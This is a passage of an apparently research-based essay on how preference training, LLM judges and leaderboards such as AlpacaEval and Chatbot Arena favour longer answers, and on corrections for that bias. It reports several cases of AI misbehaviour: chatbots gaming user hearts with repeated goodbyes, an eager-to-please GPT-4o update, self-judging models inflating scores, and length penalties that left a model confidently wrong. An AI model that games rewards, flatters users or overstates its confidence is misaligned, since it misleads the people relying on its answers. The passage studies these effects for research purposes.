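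The clearest self-reinforcing bias in this experiment was toward high scores rather than long answers. Wu and colleagues also trained the model's grading by having it compare two of its own gradings of the same answer and learn from the one it picked as better. It picked the grading with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its average grade rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which made it harder to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the grading in only two of the four rounds.

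In that case, a biased judge model helped train its successor, which was more biased. The loop would be complete if people's preference for long answers grew in a similar way. But the model learned directly from thousands of its own verdicts at a time, whereas a person who reads and approves of a long answer may learn nothing about length.

The gains from these laboratory loops also end quickly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested two ways for a model to judge itself, and with both, length-adjusted win rates fell in the third round. The paper also notes that two earlier methods, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, had shown improvement only up to three rounds. A developer would presumably stop there, so extending the growth in the table over many more rounds would be a guess.

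### When users' reactions become the reward

Meta has used feedback from live users in place of the judge. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of that reward and the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety.

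They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in how heavily hearts were weighted in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
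| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The models had learned to sound more cheerful and to say goodbye with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily trained version used "bye" about four times as often as the baseline. In one conversation it said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish.

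Answers hardly changed in length, but only because Han and colleagues made sure that their reward model's scores had little correlation with length. They knew that slight biases for length "can be magnified in policy optimization". The experiment therefore can't tell us whether users' heart reactions favour long answers, though it shows that a company can train on users' approval without lengthening answers if it guards against length bias.

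Han and colleagues' findings also hint at how misplaced confidence could earn a reward. Some of the messages with hearts were factual answers that people apparently took to be correct, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A false answer that users believed could thus have scored as well as a true one. But hearts were most common in conversations about personal matters, recommendations and writing, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where there is often no right answer.

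OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please, and that the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

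OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training before. In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI describes such feedback as one way it teaches models to behave. It admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users reacted favourably in live comparisons, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A behaviour that users like can therefore be favoured twice, first by the reward in training and then in the choice of which model to release. Public complaints, which came within days, put a stop to the flattery. Flattery is easy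 to notice and to mock on social media, but a gradual increase in length would be less likely to provoke the same reaction.

These cases show that users' approval influences the training of large commercial assistants, which a loop requires. They don't show whether users approve more of longer answers, because Meta's researchers had removed any effect of length and OpenAI was explaining flattery. Three days was also too short for the update to change anyone's tastes and for those new tastes to influence another round of training.

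Users may pass different biases on to a model than paid raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief tends to favour the answer that shares it. Users nearly always judge answers to their own prompts. But the conjecture is untested, and it may not apply to length. A user who only wanted to know whether thawed meat was safe to refreeze can tell that a plain yes was enough, while a paid rater has to guess how much detail the user wanted.

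### Answer length from one release to the next

If a loop had been running across the industry, we might expect each generation of assistants to write longer answers than the last. The AlpacaEval figures that Liu and colleagues list include three releases of GPT-4. Answers averaged 2,049 characters for the November 2023 release, 1,802 for April 2024 and 1,873 for May 2024.

Answer length does not grow steadily across these three releases, but they span only six months and are now old. OpenAI had also known since 2022 that its models were too wordy, and may have corrected for it. Lengths could stay flat because there is no loop or because developers keep suppressing one. Rising lengths would also be hard to interpret, because a more capable model may produce more useful content.

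Developers also use each other's models as a guide to answer length. Liu and colleagues didn't penalise length in their first round because most leading models on AlpacaEval already wrote answers of about 2,000 characters. A convention like this could keep answers at a certain length for years, whatever users want.

### Whether exposure changes what people like

None of the experiments described so far compared the preferences of people used to long answers with those of people used to short ones. The difference could also be too small for an ordinary study to detect. In the example of a strengthening preference, when two answers differ by 60 tokens, raters choose the longer one 53% of the time at first and 55% of the time after one round. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 8,500 independent choices from people who had used the original model and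 as many from people who had used the wordier one. If the answers differed by 200 tokens, the rates would be 60% and 67%, and researchers would need only about 800 choices per group.

A company could make the comparison with little extra effort. Meta had already randomly assigned people to different versions of its chatbot. If some versions wrote longer answers, Meta could later show everyone the same replies and check whether people used to longer answers gave a larger share of their heart reactions to long replies.

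Weak evidence suggests that users' tastes are fairly stable. Han and colleagues' reward model, fitted to past reactions, predicted differences in how often users gave hearts to ten versions of Meta's chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. The predictions would probably have been worse if each version had quickly changed what users liked. But hearts mostly reflect tone, and Han and colleagues don't report how long people had used each version, so a slow change in users' taste for length could easily have gone unnoticed.

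If exposure did change raters' taste, the usual quality checks might not reveal it. Developers often check for unreliable judgements by measuring how much raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that conditions shared by all the raters can bias them in the same direction, which doesn't show up as disagreement. The paper is about raters' working conditions, but the argument would also apply to raters who all use similar assistants at home. They could all come to favour longer answers without disagreeing any more than before. Developers could check for this by regularly giving new raters a fixed set of old answer pairs and comparing their choices with the original ones.

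### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Exposure could also weaken the loop, because people who keep finding that long, confident answers are wrong may stop trusting them and then stop rewarding them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an assistant's record in this way.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time, or never, depending on the participant. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth.

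When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they weren't told the answer, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that an assistant's record made no difference without this feedback. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong every time.

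This evidence counts partly against the claim about a loop. People's trust was high from the start, didn't grow as they used a reliable assistant, and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, people relied on an AI adviser 83% of the time and on a human one 65% of the time. If users already trust assistants this much, longer answers may have little room to raise their confidence further with each round of training. But five conversations in one sitting are a poor guide to years of use, and the experiments didn't vary the length of answers or test which kind people preferred.

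The brake also seems weak when an assistant is right fairly often. In the first experiment, which told 123 students the correct answers, the assistant that had always been right shifted their confidence by 14 points more than the one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). The difference in how often it persuaded them was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Telling an assistant that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time would take many more conversations.

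In everyday use, how soon people discover a mistake depends on the subject. A programmer who runs faulty code may see it fail within a minute, but someone who gets bad advice about storing meat will usually eat the meat, feel fine and never find out. Even people who discover a mistake may already have given the answer a thumbs-up, and few will go back to change it. The training data then reflects their confidence when they read the answer and omits what they learned later.

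It is also unclear whether people would blame a wrong answer on its length. Someone misled by a long explanation might ask for shorter answers in future, which would slow the growth in length, or for even more detail so they can check the reasoning, which would speed it up. In both cases, the person would trust the assistant less.

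## Two leaderboards that correct for length

Developers choose which trained model to release, and if they choose by a ranking that favours length, they reward length a second time. The released model may then write longer answers even if training had little effect on length.

Two well-known rankings are AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote. Neither corrected for length at first, but both now estimate how models would compare if their answers were equally long.

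### A one-sentence prompt and a 40-point swing

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble those that people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early open model. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

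The original designers left length uncontrolled because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data they examined. But developers could exploit the judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could be done by asking several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

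| Win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than 40 points. Claude 2.1 scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise. Some of these differences may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. But a developer could raise a model's rank on this leaderboard without improving the model.

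### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues corrected the win rate with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(tested model's answer preferred) = σ(model term + length term + question term)

length term = φ · tanh(d / s)

The model term is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline, after accounting for the other two terms. In the length term, d is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight the judge seems to give to the length difference. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the first 1,000 extra characters count for more than the next 1,000. The question term allows for the baseline being better at some kinds of question, such as coding, than at others.

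The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question using all the models together. They then fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. To get a model's length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability of a win on each question and averaged the results.

Suppose a wordy model and a terse one answer the same question, the first using 1,000 characters more than the baseline and the second 1,000 fewer. If s is 1,000 and φ is 0.8 for both models, their length terms are 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61 and 0.8 × tanh(−1) ≈ −0.61. The value of φ and the other coefficients below are invented.

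| | Wordy model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Question term | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Length term | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Sum | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 58% | 42% |
| Chance of winning with the length term at zero | 43% | 57% |

The correction reverses their order. It removes only the advantage, estimated by regression, that the model got from giving longer answers than the baseline, and adds no penalty for length itself.

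On the real leaderboard, the correction made prompts for detail or brevity affect scores much less. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the typical variation across the three prompts fell from 25% of a model's score to 10%.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with human voters. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, and the correction raised the rank correlation (1 means identical order) from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The Arena did not yet correct for length, so its ranking included any preference voters had for long answers. If correcting for length brought AlpacaEval's judge closer to those voters, the judge had probably been giving length more weight than they did, as Saito and colleagues also concluded about GPT-4.

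| | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

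Closed models mostly wrote shorter answers and rose after the length correction. Dubois and colleagues report that the models that fell furthest were open ones that had gone through RLHF, which they consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length. Those developers may not have been targeting the leaderboard. Ordinary preference training could have lengthened the answers by itself, and the uncorrected leaderboard would then have made the longer answers look like an improvement.

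Controlling for length doesn't remove the judge's other biases. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. But the five models they compared ranked in the same order with three different judges.

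### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched the project in 2023, and the project has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier for reward models, but estimates one strength for each model instead of one score for each answer.

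LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the formula: their length in tokens, and how many headers, lists and pieces of bold text they contain. Each feature is a relative difference, which for length is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 130/170, or 0.76, for the 150-word and 20-word answers about thawed meat, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words. The regression then estimates the models' strengths and the weight of each feature together, and LMSYS ranks the models by strength alone.

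| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features to make these coefficients comparable. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51% of the time.

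Lists seem to matter much less once the regression includes length (their coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031), so most of their apparent appeal comes from appearing in longer answers. Adding formatting to the regression hardly changes the coefficient for length, so voters' apparent preference for long answers is not mainly a preference for headers and lists.

Correcting for both changed the order of some well-known models considerably. (LMSYS allowed ties, so several models could share sixth place.)

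| Rank in August 2024 | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small and cheap, had been level with or ahead of much larger models, and style explains much of that. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, correcting for formatting alone made a bigger difference than correcting for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients are small. A model's rank also depends on how far its style differs from its rivals', and when length isn't in the regression, correcting for formatting removes some of the effect of length too.

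### The Llama 4 Maverick that voters saw

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and advertised a high Arena score that a different version had earned. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had submitted Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version.

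LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the model as experimental and "optimized for conversationality", and the rules at the time did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

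LMArena added the released version to the ranking within days. By 11 April, that version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by AIChief (2025).

Length alone can't explain the gap between the two versions, because they also differed in tone and perhaps in ability. Later that month, LMArena extended style control to cover emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five levels of tone from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell after the extended correction, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient was −0.004 for emojis and 0.029 for a very positive tone, compared with 0.238 for length. So the emojis that people mocked may have won Maverick fewer votes than the length of its answers, unless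 its tone was far more unusual than its length.

It is also unclear how Meta produced the experimental version. The Llama 4 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta may have given this version more preference training, or it may have tried several versions and submitted the one people liked best, and either would fit LMArena's description.

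### What developers may still do

Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to list a model before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that it is identical to the model it will release. The developer must release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

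Prompts can also change a model's style without retraining it, as the AlpacaEval tests showed. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The current version omits that sentence but doesn't forbid the practice.

These rules stop a developer from advertising one model and releasing another, but they still let it choose a model by its votes. Developers can test several unreleased versions under false names, and Arena privately gives them the results, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. Arena had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025 (Arena, 2025). It tells visitors in its FAQ that their votes can "directly influence which models move forward". According to The Decoder, LMArena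 considers it "a positive thing" to help developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

Choosing among versions of a model by votes can turn a small preference for length into a nearly certain win for the wordier version, without any training or change in voters' taste. Suppose a developer has two equally good versions. One wins half its comparisons, and the other wins 56% because its answers are one unit longer than its rivals'. If each gets 1,000 votes against similar rivals, the minimum Arena collects on each model it tests, the wordier version will come out ahead more than 99 times in 100.

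The developer can avoid this by using the style-controlled score. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the ranking, shows that style control was the default view for text models in October 2026. A developer who competes for rank in that view gains little from length. But a developer who cares more about keeping customers may still prefer the uncorrected votes, because customers see the answers at their full length.

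### Whether voters' taste has changed

Arena fits the same kind of regression to new votes, so its length coefficient is a rare record of people's preferences over time. If reading long answers makes people value length more, the coefficient should tend to rise.

The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, which appears to be the latest numerical value LMArena has published. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to 25 July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. In the earlier example of a preference that strengthens with exposure, one round of training made the preference 72% stronger. The same increase would have raised the coefficient from 0.249 to about 0.43, and LMArena would probably not have called that stable.

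This counts against a fast loop among Arena's voters, but it can't rule out a slow one. The April regression also included tone and emojis, which could have lowered the length coefficient slightly. The size of a unit depends on how much answer lengths vary, which changes as new models arrive. Voters also come and go, so a stable average could hide a growing taste for length among people who have used assistants for years. And the coefficient reflects any useful content that comes with length, so it could have stayed level even if voters came to like padding more and added content less.

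Another finding in Arena's changelog may reflect an effect of what people have just read on how they vote. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models. It found that models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat had an advantage, and it added a term to the regression to remove that advantage. Perhaps people had grown used to one company's style, but a model may also write better when it continues from text like its own. LMArena had found earlier that Gemini models did better in long conversations when the previous answers came from other Gemini models. The changelog also doesn't mention length, so the finding is at most a reason to look for an effect of exposure.

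### Does the correction punish thorough answers?

Hu and colleagues argue against treating the preference for long answers as a preference for length itself. They found that the amount of information in GPT-4's answers rose with the number of words, and concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. If they are right, a ranking that removes the effect of length also removes part of the credit models get for giving readers more information.

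The invented raters described earlier show how this could happen. They cared only about content, but chose the longer answer in 62 of 100 pairs because it usually covered more. A regression that included only length would give the longer answer an advantage of ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The correction would then remove that advantage from a model whose longer answers won because they covered more.

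Something similar is probably true of real voters. Longer answers do better in the Arena's own votes, but in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the artificially lengthened answers only a third of the time. Most likely, longer answers in ordinary use also tend to have something else voters want, although Arena voters in a hurry may also rely on length more than the raters in that test did. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation might make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length.

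A correction can also reward answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because every bad answer was also short and the regression attributed the losses to length. They therefore added a small penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

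Length control removes only the average benefit of being longer, so a model whose long answers contain more than other answers of that length keeps its advantage. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible, its length-controlled win rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. The June 2023 GPT-4's rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. Length-controlled win rates also match Chatbot Arena better than uncorrected ones do, which suggests that the correction did not remove much that people value, since Arena voters gave full credit for thoroughness.

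Comparing answers that are actually similar in length avoids some of the guesswork. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval with baseline answers of several lengths, so that each answer is compared with a baseline in the same length range. They used it to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, at three sizes, before and after DPO. DPO raised the win rate on both versions of the test, but by more on the original. So the models had improved even when length was matched, but by less than the original win rate suggested.

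Their test may also bring LLM judges' preferences closer to people's. In one of their examples, which is only weak evidence, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred the much shorter baseline answer. When the two answers were similar in length, GPT-4 and people agreed.

How much to correct for length may depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. For instance, a longer search answer may report more sources, and it would be odd to treat that as merely a matter of style.

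For a developer choosing between models, the length-controlled score is usually the better guide, because one sentence in the prompt can make a good model's answers longer but can't make a weak model's long answers good. The uncorrected votes are also useful for judging which assistant people will like as it stands. Correcting for length doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that win rates alone cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another trait or gone too far, a problem that also affects length penalties in training.

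### Preferring an answer and believing it

Neither ranking measures whether anyone believed a wrong answer. AlpacaEval has no human readers. Arena's voters choose the better of two answers, and someone can prefer the longer one for its advice on wrapping meat while doubting what it says about safety. Both answers may also be wrong, and a vote for one doesn't show that the voter believed it.

Even after correcting for style, a leaderboard based on votes measures preference rather than accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on both people's votes and the factual accuracy of answers. With accuracy checks on the answers people voted on, Arena could measure how often voters choose a wrong answer over a right one, and whether they do so more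 often when the wrong one is longer. That would be a better measure of misplaced confidence than any length coefficient, although people may vote for a wrong answer without believing it.

To measure belief, Arena could ask some voters how likely each answer is to be right, and include long and short versions of answers with known mistakes. Such answers would not be hard to produce, since Wu and Aji made a set of them in *Style Over Substance* to study how crowd workers, experts and language models judge flawed answers. Some voters should see only one answer, as users normally do. Correcting the ranking for length also does not change the length of the answers users read.

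## A length penalty that shortened answers and raised stated confidence

Developers have to correct for length during training to change the length of the answers people read. Several methods do this, and most shorten answers with little apparent loss of quality. But in one experiment, a length penalty also slightly raised a model's stated confidence and made its answers correct much less often.

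### Five ways to take length out of training

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount, α, from the reward for every token in an answer. In the one-round formula, this penalty offsets b, the reward for each extra token, so the average length after training becomes:

new mean = m + (b − α)·s²/β

With the earlier values, answers grow by 144 tokens without a penalty. A penalty of 0.002 per token would cancel that growth, and one of 0.003 would leave answers 72 tokens shorter than before training. Developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error, because b differs between reward models and changes as the model's answers change. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tested fixed penalties. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers above ordinary answers of the same length, but below those from the paper's own method.

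That method, ODIN, uses a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The model is trained so that the two scores together predict raters' choices. Extra training terms push the length score to track the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length score and train on the quality score alone. The quality score predicted 69.2% of raters' choices, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model, and its correlation with length was −0.03. Eight students who compared answers of similar length from models trained with ODIN and with a fixed penalty preferred ODIN's. This advantage may not carry over to other data. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method using the WebGPT preferences, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that it won 28% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 31%, with answers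 about a fifth shorter.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract a penalty from, so *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts the penalty into the training objective. A pair changes the model less when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, because the formula attributes part of the preference to length, and more when the chosen answer is shorter. Chosen answers in the data were barely longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in conversations, 38 against 35 in summaries), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. With the penalty, answers stayed close to the starting model's length.

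The effect on quality is less clear. Park and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher at equal length, but that figure compares runs with different values of β. When β was held at 0.05, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen fell from about 56% without the penalty to 45% with it. They describe the drops on summaries as not statistically significant, but with 256 summaries per model, a gap of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which would usually count as significant. GPT-4's bias toward longer text may explain some of the drop. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different change to DPO made answers 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance.

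*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. For each answer, the method fits a line through the scores of other answers of similar length, refits it with less weight on outliers, and subtracts the score the line predicts for that length from the actual score. Suppose the 150-word answer about thawed meat scores 1.4, where answers of that length average 1.2, and the 20-word answer scores 1.0, where short answers average 0.7. The corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the short answer now ranks higher. The correction is fair only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, training with DPO on corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

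The last method changes the data. Kim, Oh and Lee fitted a reward model to their pairs of answers, which separate content from verbosity, and used it to train a small language model. The language model's length-controlled win rate was 37%, compared with 19% after ordinary training, and its answers were shorter. But they checked the reward model for length bias only on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, so a reward model that had become biased against long answers would also have passed.

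### One small model and three penalties

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also measured stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is right. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting with four different random seeds.

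The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is related to PPO. PPO trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to the same prompt, four in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

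The table shows how a penalty can change which answers training favours. The lengths and scores are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Score after a penalty of 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 10 | −7.6 |
| B | 200 | 9 | −7.0 |
| C | 160 | 8 | −4.8 |
| D | 140 | 7 | −4.2 |
| Average | 180 | 8.5 | −5.9 |

Training would make A and B more likely without the penalty but C and D more likely with it, even though the reward model scored C and D lower.

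To measure stated confidence, Lamparth and colleagues asked each trained model 1,000 short-answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each guess matched the reference answer. The researchers measured length separately, on ordinary chat prompts.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
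|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a length penalty did not change the model's confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the later changes. The model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions held steady, so it did not get worse at everything.

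The model's stated confidence was only 4 points higher with the highest length penalty than with no penalty. The bigger problem was that its accuracy fell by 15 points without a matching drop in confidence. As a result, confidence exceeded accuracy by 43 points with the highest penalty, up from 24 points without one.

The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, random variation in the questions can't explain such a wide interval, so accuracy must have differed considerably between the four runs. It may have fallen sharply in one or two of them and changed little in the others.

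The highest penalty also went beyond preventing growth and made answers 11% shorter than they were originally, which is when the clear damage appeared. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training cut them off at 256. In the runs by Li and colleagues, the same reward model doubled the length of another model's answers. A penalty of 4 returned the average length to about its starting point, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were then too small for four runs to distinguish clearly from chance. Testing penalties of 1, 2 and 3 on a model whose answers do grow would show whether developers can prevent the growth without this damage.

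### Why shorter answers might sound surer

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty led training to increase stated confidence instead of length. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. If the reward model already scores confident wording higher, dropping the hedge both avoids that penalty and raises the model's score.

Independent evidence for that preference comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward models score otherwise identical answers higher when the confidence stated at the end is higher. *One Bias After Another*, which shares three of its researchers with the penalty experiment, found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. The preference may come from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that raters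 marked down expressions of uncertainty, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), who found that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

If the reward model's taste for confident wording were driving the change, though, we might expect ordinary training to raise stated confidence too, and it didn't. A penalty can raise confidence even when the reward is indifferent to it. Shapira and colleagues' result, that a trait shifts by roughly its covariance with the reward divided by β, also applies to the part of the reward that the penalty adds:

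change in trait = −α · cov(length, trait) / β

Here cov is the covariance between length and the trait among the starting model's answers to a prompt. If longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative, and penalising length raises confidence. Suppose stated confidence drops 5 points for every extra 100 tokens. A penalty that shortens answers by 144 tokens would then raise stated confidence by about 7 points, simply because the starting model's shorter answers were already more confident.

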